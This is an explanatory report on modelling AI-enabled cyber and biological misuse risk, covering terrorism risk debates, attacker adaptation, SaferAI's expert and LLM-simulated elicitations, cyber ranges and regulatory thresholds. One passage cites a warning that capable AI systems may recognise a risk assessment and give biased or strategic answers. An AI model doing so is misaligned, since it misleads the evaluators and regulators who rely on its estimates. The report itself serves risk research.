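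- A *game-theoretic model* lets both sides choose, and varies the consequences at random to reflect how uncertain they are.

DHS (2008) disputed the draft in a technical review, saying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' objectives when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that a model in which terrorists always cause the greatest possible harm amounts to worst-case planning, because it assumes they know which early choices lead to that harm. Even the US government, after a decade of developing such models, could not always predict an attack's consequences. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and DHS said those data did not exist.

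This is a good objection to assuming perfect attackers, but it doesn't justify keeping choice probabilities fixed when defences change. The objection also depends on terrorists planning poorly, which AI assistance could change. DHS added that a simpler decision analysis it had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the assessment's priorities, but agreement between two analyses from the same programme is only weak evidence that either is right.

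### The case for conditional probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the method more generally in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Ezell and another co-author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had written the expert opinion that DHS attached to its review. Brown, on the other side, had been a member of the committee.

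Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability, whether it concerns a machine or a terrorist, is conditional on what the estimator knows. The analyst can therefore start from a baseline of current defences, motives and capabilities, and estimate again when something changes. For example, equipping airliners with countermeasures to shoulder-fired missiles may deter people from using those missiles, so the analyst should re-estimate the probability of such an attack. But it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence, so Ezell and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers the revised estimate alongside the baseline.

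Ezell and colleagues also point out that an analyst can model either side's moves as decisions or as uncertain events. This gives four combinations, and they consider none of them uniquely correct. They describe the committee's decision tree as treating the attacker's moves as decisions and the defender's as uncertain events. A game treats both as decisions, and an event tree treats both as uncertain events.

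Refusing to give a probability has drawbacks too. In 1951, American intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### When the attacker knows more

Re-estimating doesn't help if the attacker has relevant information the analyst lacks. In the main example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 0.3 probability of success and attack B has 0.6. The attacker can try only one and wants only to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 by concentrating on one attack, or to 200,000 by preparing for both.

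If the attacker can't find out beforehand whether B will work, they seem certain to choose it, so the defender should apparently concentrate on B. If the attacker can find out, they use B when it will work, which has probability 0.6, and A otherwise. The table gives the expected number of deaths in each case, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last column, the attacker can research both attacks, and uses A if both would work.

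| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns whether each will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Prepare for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker learns nothing. If the defender doesn't know how much the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend a *robust* decision, which makes the worst expected result as good as possible. Here that means preparing for both attacks, which results in 60,000 more expected deaths in the first column but 198,000 fewer in the last.

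Brown and Cox also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, since they would call off attacks that were going to fail. Their own figures don't support this. An attacker who learns nothing succeeds with probability 0.60, while one who can research B succeeds with probability

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.72

An attacker who can research both attacks also succeeds with probability 0.72. This attacker launches fewer attacks, but every one succeeds. An AI system that helped only with reconnaissance could therefore raise the probability of the top event without making either attack easier, and a tree with fixed weights would not show the increase.

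Past success rates can mislead the defender as well. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attack A succeeded in 46% of attempts and attack B in only 11%, so A looks like the greater danger. But the attackers included elite and ordinary members:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

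Attack B is easier for both groups. A has the higher overall success rate only because elite members carried out most of the A attacks. If the defender strengthened the defences against A and everyone switched to B, with each group's success rate for B unchanged, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. Skill is a common cause here, so an analyst who modelled each type of attacker separately would notice the reversal. The predicted increase relies on the elite's 91% success rate with B, which comes from only eleven attacks and might not hold for a thousand more.

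Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they themselves lack. That is true, but they can still estimate how likely attackers are to learn something, as in the table of expected deaths. The example shows that leaving out the attacker's research can lead to a bad decision, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers may learn, and want them to do so.

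They also cite research by Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of other nations, combatants and political leaders slightly less accurately than random guessing. If so, that is a serious problem for estimates of what attackers will choose, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a technical step will succeed.

### Old habits or the better option?

The same problem affects estimates of uplift. Suppose that attackers can try only one of two options. Without AI, option A succeeds with probability 0.4 and option B with 0.2, and 90% of attackers choose A. AI then raises option B to 0.6 and leaves A unchanged (all invented). The baseline is

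(0.9 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.38

The result with AI depends on how many attackers switch:

| Share choosing B with AI | Probability of success | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (old habits) | 0.42 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.3 times |
| 100% (everyone switches) | 0.60 | 1.6 times |

If everyone switches, the probability rises by 0.22. Of this, 0.04 comes from attackers who were already using B and 0.18 from the switch. An analyst who takes the weights from past incidents would miss most of the effect, because those incidents reflect what attackers preferred before the AI system existed.

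It is just as risky to assume that every attacker immediately finds the best option. Criminals who attack hundreds of companies a year can learn from experience which method works, but somebody planning a single attack can't. An analyst who can't estimate how quickly attackers will switch should publish two results, one assuming they keep their old habits and one assuming they choose the best option. Here, the range from 0.42 to 0.60 is more informative than a single figure based on a guess.

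Switching also reduces the benefit of safeguards. Suppose that everyone now uses B, and a new safeguard cuts B's probability of success from 0.6 to 0.1. With fixed weights, the probability of the top event also falls to 0.1, but if attackers go back to A, it falls only to 0.4. Attackers can also switch between scenarios. If small companies fixed the weaknesses in their internet-facing systems, SaferAI's ransomware model would show a large drop in risk, but some groups would probably start using stolen passwords, which that model doesn't cover.

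### Trying again

An attacker who fails can often try again. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 0.40 after ten attempts and 0.99 after a hundred. But attempts against the same target are rarely independent, because they face the same defences. Suppose that half of all targets have a weakness that attackers exploit with probability 0.1 per attempt, and the other half have none (invented figures). A first attempt on a randomly chosen target still succeeds with probability 0.05, but the chance of at least one success is 0.33 after ten attempts and only 0.50 after a hundred, because repeated attempts don't help against targets without the weakness.

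A failure can also change the next attempt. It may alert the defender or teach the attacker something. In each of these invented cases, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1:

- If later attempts have the same chance, three attempts give 0.27.
- If the attacker learns, and the next two attempts have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 0.50.
- If the defender reacts, and they have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, it is 0.16.

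Retrying a single step can help far more than restarting the whole attack. Take five required steps that each succeed with probability 0.5, independently. One run through all five succeeds with probability 0.03, and three complete runs raise this to only 0.09. But an attacker who can try each step three times completes it with probability 0.875, and completes all five with probability

0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51

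This doesn't work if a failed step makes the attacker lose earlier progress, for example because the defender has noticed. A question that asks experts to estimate a step should therefore state how many tries the attacker gets.

AI can make it easier to retry an attack. In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list more frequent attacks and a higher chance of success at each step as separate effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group makes 100 careful attempts a year and 10% succeed. It then uses AI agents to make 1,000 cruder attempts a year, of which 4% succeed. Successes rise from 10 to 40 a year, even though each attempt is less than half as likely to succeed. Somebody who looked only at the top event's probability per attempt would wrongly conclude that AI had made the attackers less dangerous.

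If an attempt means a whole campaign against one company, retries should raise the probability of success. If it means a single try, they should raise the number of attempts instead. Doing both would count the retries twice.

### Defenders respond too

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed set of defences. But an attack can last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other, and both sides' methods change from month to month. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack can cover the risk over a year, let alone several years.

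Suppose a new AI system raises the probability that an attempted attack succeeds from 0.10 to 0.30, and six months later defenders reduce it to 0.12 (invented figures). If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average is 0.21, so an estimate from the first six months is too high for the year as a whole and one from the last six is too low. If attackers expect the new defences and make five sixths of their attempts in the first six months, the average rises to 0.27. The annual figure therefore depends on how fast defenders respond and how attackers time their attempts around that response.

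### What would a more dynamic model need?

Each remedy replaces some fixed probabilities with other estimates, and some of those are harder to obtain.

| Remedy | What the analyst has to supply |
|---|---|
| Frequent re-estimation | New expert estimates and recent evidence for every update |
| Decision model | Attackers' aims, their options, and what they believe about each option |
| Game model | The same for defenders, plus what each side can see of the other's moves |
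| Time-indexed nodes | How each probability changes over time, and how each side's actions affect it |
| Agent-based simulation | Rules of behaviour for every type of attacker and defender, and data to check the resulting patterns |

Frequent re-estimation is the simplest remedy because it leaves the tree unchanged. Touzet and colleagues also want analysts to keep updating their models with new evaluations, incidents and tests in which experts try to misuse a system. But a SaferAI model takes up to a month of part-time work. If each update took as long as the original, updating nine models every quarter could take 36 months of part-time work a year. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought the field had too few resources to keep up.

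The baseline also becomes harder to update as attackers adopt AI, because fewer attacks will happen without AI and investigators may not be able to identify them. Jackson and colleagues expect that estimating uplift may eventually require experiments in which people attempt tasks with and without AI. New estimates also describe only attackers' latest behaviour, so they can't be used to predict how attackers will respond to future defences.

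Decision and game models can address that question, but they need information about attackers' aims and beliefs. That information may be easier to get for ransomware groups, which mostly want money, than for terrorists with several aims. If the analyst guesses the aims wrong, the calculated choices will also be wrong, even though they look less arbitrary than an expert's probability.

*Time-indexed nodes* repeat each variable for successive periods, so that this month's attacks can affect next month's defences without creating a loop, which a standard Bayesian network can't contain. Estimating nine steps separately for each of twelve months would require 108 probabilities instead of nine. Giving each step a starting value and one rate of change would reduce that to 18 numbers, but the analyst would have to assume that the change is regular.

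*Agent-based simulation* represents individual attackers and defenders who follow rules, such as "switch methods after three failures", and shows what happens when many of them interact. It could reproduce how a new method spreads between groups, but incident records rarely show why a group switched or how often it had failed, so different rules might fit the same records and give different forecasts.

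Analysts could also avoid predicting attackers' choices. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) looks for a measure of how difficult a cyberattack is, to use instead of its likelihood. The researchers had no usable measure yet and planned exercises to learn how to assess one. Difficulty would depend less on attackers' intentions, but a regulator couldn't tell from it how many attacks to expect.

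For most of today's AI risk models, a sensible compromise is to estimate the technical steps with a tree and test a range of assumptions about attackers' choices. The analyst can run the tree assuming that attackers keep their old habits, that they choose their best option, and that defenders respond in a plausible way. A game model is worth the extra work if those results would lead to different decisions about defence and there is good evidence about what the attackers want.

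## What have these models found, and how far can the figures be trusted?

SaferAI's cyber study of December 2025 gives numerical results for all nine of its scenarios, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware against a small enterprise. A language model produced the estimates for the other eight. How far the results can be trusted therefore depends on how closely the model's estimates match the experts', and on whether either set matches what attackers can really do.

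### Nine experts and five personas

The nine human experts followed the *IDEA protocol*, a variant of the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate, with a range and written reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and reasons. In this study they did so in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records.
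3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues explain that the discussion serves to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. It isn't meant to produce a consensus.

The workshop on the ransomware model revealed factual disagreements that an average of the experts' estimates would have hidden. Some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, citing LockBit, a group that asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI can't remove that barrier, but other experts thought newcomers might work without joining an established group. The experts also disagreed strongly about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay, because they couldn't tell whether a system that is good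 at hacking puzzles would also be good at negotiating.

Only nine of the 43 experts approached took part, so they may not be typical. Someone who already thinks AI matters for hacking may well be more willing to spend weeks estimating its effect.

Murray and colleagues created their simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt five personas. The model first had to work out what solving a given benchmark task involves. It then made an initial estimate, considered what that estimate's range would imply, and gave a final answer. The team used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

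The Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by drawing values from curves fitted to each expert's best guess and range. The spread of its results reflects uncertainty about the long-run average but not random variation from year to year. If the experts were certain that ten attacks a year succeed on average (an invented figure), every run would return ten, although the number in a real year could easily be anywhere from 5 to 15. The simulated range is therefore too narrow to forecast next year's losses.

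### Results for the nine scenarios

The table shows whether modelled attackers with the best AI of October 2025 did better or worse than the baseline. The middle column covers the whole risk equation, and the last covers only the probability that an attempt succeeds.

| Scenario | Expected annual harm | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing by an amateur | higher (largest increase) | higher |
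| Data theft with purchased passwords | higher | no improvement |
| Access broker | higher | higher |
| Denial of service (overloading a company's systems) | higher | higher |
| Ransomware, small enterprise | higher | higher |
| Ransomware, large enterprise | lower | higher |
| Sabotage of a small electricity utility | higher | higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity utility | higher | higher |
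| State espionage against a weapons manufacturer | lower | lower |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose significantly further with an AI system that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The simulated experts attributed the large increase for amateur phishing to AI's ability to write personalised e-mails and gather information about their recipients. Otherwise, the increases showed no clear relation to the attackers' skill, so the study doesn't support the common idea that AI mainly helps beginners, or the idea that it mainly helps experts.

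The paired scenarios gave no clear evidence that AI lets ransomware groups take on bigger victims. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. More attackers chose large utilities as AI improved, but successful attacks on large utilities increased less than successful attacks on small ones.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each term of the risk equation contributed to the change. They compared logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. For example, suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2, their attempts by 1.1, the probability of success by 1.6 and the harm by 1.1 (invented figures). Expected harm then rises by a factor of 2.3, and the probability of success accounts for

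log 1.6 / log 2.32 ≈ 56%

of the increase. In the study, no term was the main driver across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would attract the police. A fault tree for the probability of success therefore covers only part of AI's effect, and in some scenarios a small part.

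Five tactics contributed most within the probability of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. This result is weaker than it looks because, in the ransomware model, the team re-estimated only these five technical steps for AI, so no other technical step could have contributed.

The published uncertainty ranges also need some care because they leave out uncertainty about the baseline, whose own ranges were often very wide. Each published range is the middle half of the simulated results with AI, divided by a single average for the baseline.

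### Why AI sometimes seems to lower the risk

AI could make attackers less effective. In the two scenarios where expected harm fell, the simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, though they expected that a leading state's cyber unit would probably be competent enough to limit these problems. Attackers can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help, so a large decrease in expected harm would be surprising.

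Murray and colleagues identified a second cause, which has nothing to do with AI. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation uses a curve whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million, with limits of $0.2 million and $10 million, and averages about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then says that AI would raise the most likely ransom to $1.2 million, with limits of $0.6 million and $2 million. Although the expert expects ransoms to rise, the model's average falls by about half, to $1.2 million, because the expert left out the rare, very large payments.

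The team found the same effect in individual terms of three other models, but increases in other terms outweighed it. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on how a language model expresses uncertainty, and some of the seven increases may be too small. One remedy would be to ask the experts how AI changes each point of the baseline range, including the highest value, instead of asking them for a new range.

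Another anomaly is that the simulated experts sometimes predicted less benefit to attackers from an AI system that could solve a harder benchmark task, although such a system can by definition solve the easier ones too. Their estimates may have reflected how closely each task resembled the attack step, instead of what the AI could do overall. Or the tasks may have been ranked in the wrong order, and the language model's estimates reflected their actual difficulty. The human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but these experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers in order.

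### Where people and simulated experts disagree

In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

These differences multiply. If five step probabilities were each 6% too low, the probability of success would be about 27% too low. If two quantities were each 70% too low, the harm would be

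0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

of the human figure, or about eleven times smaller. This agrees with the published totals, in which the increase estimated by humans was sometimes more than ten times as large. An analyst who wants only the probability of the top event can therefore take some comfort from the comparison, but one who wants the expected harm can't.

The human total is also problematic because its average lies above the middle half of the simulated results. At least three quarters of the runs therefore gave a smaller increase than the average. The headline figure depends on a minority of very high results, and people find extreme outcomes particularly hard to estimate.

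The two calculations also assumed somewhat different AI systems. Each used a Cybench task to represent the best systems of October 2025, but the fastest human team had solved the task in the human version in 11 minutes and the one in the simulated version in 43 minutes. The humans therefore predicted a larger effect from a weaker system, at least as measured by that benchmark.

Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have systematically underestimated the total risk. This is plausible if the human experts were right, but all nine humans could have estimated too high, even though their estimates were closer to each other than to the language model's.

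### Testing the simulated experts

SaferAI ran four tests before using simulated experts widely. According to Murray and colleagues, the language model could identify from descriptions which Cybench tasks people had found hard, and it generally predicted more uplift from harder tasks. Its estimates also changed in sensible directions when the team varied the attackers' skill or the quality of the defences. In the last test, the model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Because the two groups had disagreed with each other, a match with one of them was fairly likely and is weak evidence of accuracy.

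Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a panel of simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark (Cybench, BountyBench or CyberGym), showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With the two most advanced language models as panellists, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

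When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the panels lost most or all of this advantage. That is reassuring in one way, because it shows that the estimates respond to relevant information. But knowing how well a particular AI system performs on puzzles is different from knowing how much it would help a criminal, which nobody has measured. Two other results are less encouraging:

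- The panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.
- On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had been shown. Risk models constantly ask for this kind of extrapolation.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with new simulated panels, which agreed with the human experts on most questions but differed systematically on one. The written reasons showed that this apparent disagreement about AI came from the question, which was unclear about which earlier events the experts should take as given. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates became consistent. Simulated panels could help find such faults cheaply before an analyst takes up human experts' time.

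Using one AI system to estimate how dangerous another is also risks circularity. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and could then give biased or even strategic answers. Comparing several language models would help only if the models don't share the same bias. Jackson and colleagues also doubt that policymakers would accept language models' estimates as readily as equally accurate ones from human experts.

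#### The planted errors

SaferAI's reviewer was shown twelve estimates and objected to all three of the falsified ones. This result is more impressive the fewer of the nine genuine estimates he also questioned. Someone who picked three of the twelve at random would find all the falsified ones once in 220 tries, someone who picked six would find them once in 11, and someone who objected to all twelve would always find them.

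The test was also limited to the baseline, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer could recognise a wrong estimate of AI's effect, where there are far fewer facts to check against. And reviewers only object to values that are noticeably wrong. If the true probability of a step is 50% and the model uses 60%, a careful reviewer could reasonably accept it, but nine such errors in the same direction would make the overall probability about five times too high.

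### What "the AI of October 2025" means

Each result also depends on how the team converted benchmark scores into a level of capability. For Cybench, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer ran. They assumed it would have failed the five tasks the developer left out, and that the tasks it solved were the easiest 48% of the full set. Three conversion methods gave similar answers.

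The conversion for BountyBench is much less convincing. The best published system had found five vulnerabilities, given three attempts at each. In the team's order of difficulty, from 1 to 47, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added the five numbers to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks from the easy end with a smaller total:

1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore gave the model an input in which the AI could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. Either the ranking doesn't reflect how difficult the tasks are for AI, or the AI's abilities are too uneven to describe with a single level. In both cases, an expert relying on this input would be imagining a system that didn't exist, one that reliably solves tasks 1 to 14.

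The BountyBench scores were already out of date when the team used them, because nobody had added newer systems to the public ranking. A year later, the label "state of the art" no longer fits the results. An analyst can enter newer scores, but two systems with perfect scores would get the same estimate even if one were far more useful to an attacker.

### A whole attack in one test

An alternative is to let an AI system attempt a complete attack in a simulated network, called a *cyber range*, and count how often it succeeds. Jackson and colleagues welcome this trend and cite the ranges built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, as closer to real conditions than ordinary benchmarks. One of AISI's ranges requires 32 steps. An AI system first completed it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

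If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a success rate of 30% would imply that each step succeeds with probability

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or about 96%. Ten attempts are too few to fix the overall rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to between 92% and 99% per step.

Under these assumptions, small improvements in the success rate per step have large effects on the whole attack. A system with a 93% chance of success at each step would finish about one attempt in ten, and one with a 98% chance would finish more than half. Few experts could tell these two systems apart from a description of their abilities, which is a strong reason to measure complete attacks where possible.

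The same 3 successes in 10 could also arise if 31 of the steps are almost certain to succeed and one succeeds only 30% of the time. Knowing where the failed attempts stopped would help distinguish the two cases. If all the steps are equally hard, the seven failures should be scattered, with about 12 steps completed on average, and nearly half of all attempts should fail by the end of step 16. If there is only one hard step, all seven should stop there. Mostly late failures would mean that the later steps were harder than the earlier ones, so a high average number of completed steps would count against equal difficulty, even though the success rate is consistent with it.

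The difference matters for predicting how the next AI system will perform. If the steps are equally hard, a general improvement in reliability raises the success rate quickly. If one step causes the failures, the success rate hardly rises until a system can do that step reliably, and a defender should concentrate on it.

A range also leaves out much of what SaferAI's models try to include. It tests an AI system working alone on one network, whereas real companies vary widely and the ransomware model concerns ten criminals who use AI. It doesn't measure the number of attackers or the harm they cause. The 30% therefore can't replace the 10% or so calculated earlier for ransomware with AI. As a measurement of what an AI system can do, it could replace an expert's guess, but experts would still have to estimate how much harder real targets are.

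### Estimates of biological risk

For biological attacks, even the baseline is largely guesswork. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of such attacks in recent years sets an upper bound, but a loose one. For example, if there had been no attacks in 20 comparable years (a hypothetical period), an annual probability of up to about 14% would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% level. The record also gives no information about attackers with new tools.

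Righetti used conditional estimates in two 2025 publications, one of them with Halstead. According to Murray and colleagues, the method starts with a hypothetical test result, such as AI adding 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The next step is to estimate how much more likely this would make an outcome such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

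This approach has the advantage that an experiment can check its starting condition. How much a rise of 10 percentage points matters depends heavily on the baseline, though. A rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the number of capable people by eleven, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth. If the risk is proportional to that number, the same test result could mean a very large increase in risk or a modest one. The people who would attempt an attack may also differ from typical undergraduates.

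A randomised trial has since compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI, on practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* sets the results against predictions. The forecasts in the table are medians:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
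| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, came much closer to the actual success rates than the virologists did. Both expected AI to help, but participants with AI did slightly worse in this trial. The gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance unless each group of participants had around 2,000 people.

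For a risk model, the ratio between the two columns may matter more than the percentages themselves. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. The virologists were less wrong about this ratio, even though both of their percentages were far too high. An analyst could get the best result by taking the baseline from one group and the effect of AI from another. However, this is only one trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute cautions that differences between forecaster groups are noisy.

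The trial gives some reason to doubt large estimates of uplift, including those of the human experts in the ransomware study. It is weak evidence about ransomware, because laboratory work needs manual skill that a chatbot can't supply. It also used AI systems from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what effect later ones would have. But it compared experts' predictions of AI's effect with a measured effect, which the cyber elicitation has not yet done.

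#### Asking for the total directly

Some studies skip the separate steps and estimate the outcome directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did this for worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. Experts estimated the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. Median expected damage from all such attacks also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

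This format is useful to a regulator with a threshold, who needs to know the probability of exceeding a stated amount of harm. SaferAI's average harm doesn't provide that, since an average of $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion every year or a 1% chance each year of $100 billion. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies would reduce the risk most. As with the cyber models, nobody has compared the estimates with outcomes.

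### What regulators ask for

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should model and estimate systemic risks. The Code covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and the field has no consensus on what they are. Two developers could therefore submit very different models of the same risk, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for judging them.

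Some other rules set numerical thresholds for harm. California's SB 53 concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Aviation rules also limit the probability of harm. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No one can verify that rate by observing a single aircraft, but engineers can test the parts and learn from a vast number of flights.

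SaferAI's models can't yet support a limit of this kind. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI system to add at most $1 billion a year in expected harm, and simulated experts estimated that it would add $200 million (both figures are invented). If human experts gave an estimate ten times as high, the system would exceed the limit, so the decision would depend on which group was asked. A developer would also have to account for its safeguards, which the models leave out. Krys, who co-wrote the cyber report, thinks the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, since nobody knows how attackers and defenders will behave after the first attack of a new kind.

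Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. That seems reasonable when a comparison stays the same with different experts. For instance, a security team could prioritize a step that humans and simulated experts both identify as important, even if they disagree about the total harm. It shouldn't rank one scenario above another because of a small difference that could come from the shape of a simulated expert's range.

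The evidence is strong enough to use in planning research. If two groups of experts differ by a factor of ten and most of the difference comes from the number of attackers, another hacking benchmark won't resolve the disagreement. Better data on how many groups exist and how often they attack would be more useful. A developer can also use a risk model to decide which test to run next, because a wrong answer wastes an experiment but doesn't put a dangerous system on the market.

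Publishing the numbers lets people discover later if they were wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly records then showed no rise, the modellers would have to review their estimates and the model's structure. This comparison is difficult because sources disagree widely about the cost of cybercrime, and defences may improve in the same period. A prediction about one narrow scenario, with a fixed definition of an attempt and a named source of data, would be much easier to check than one about cybercrime as a whole.
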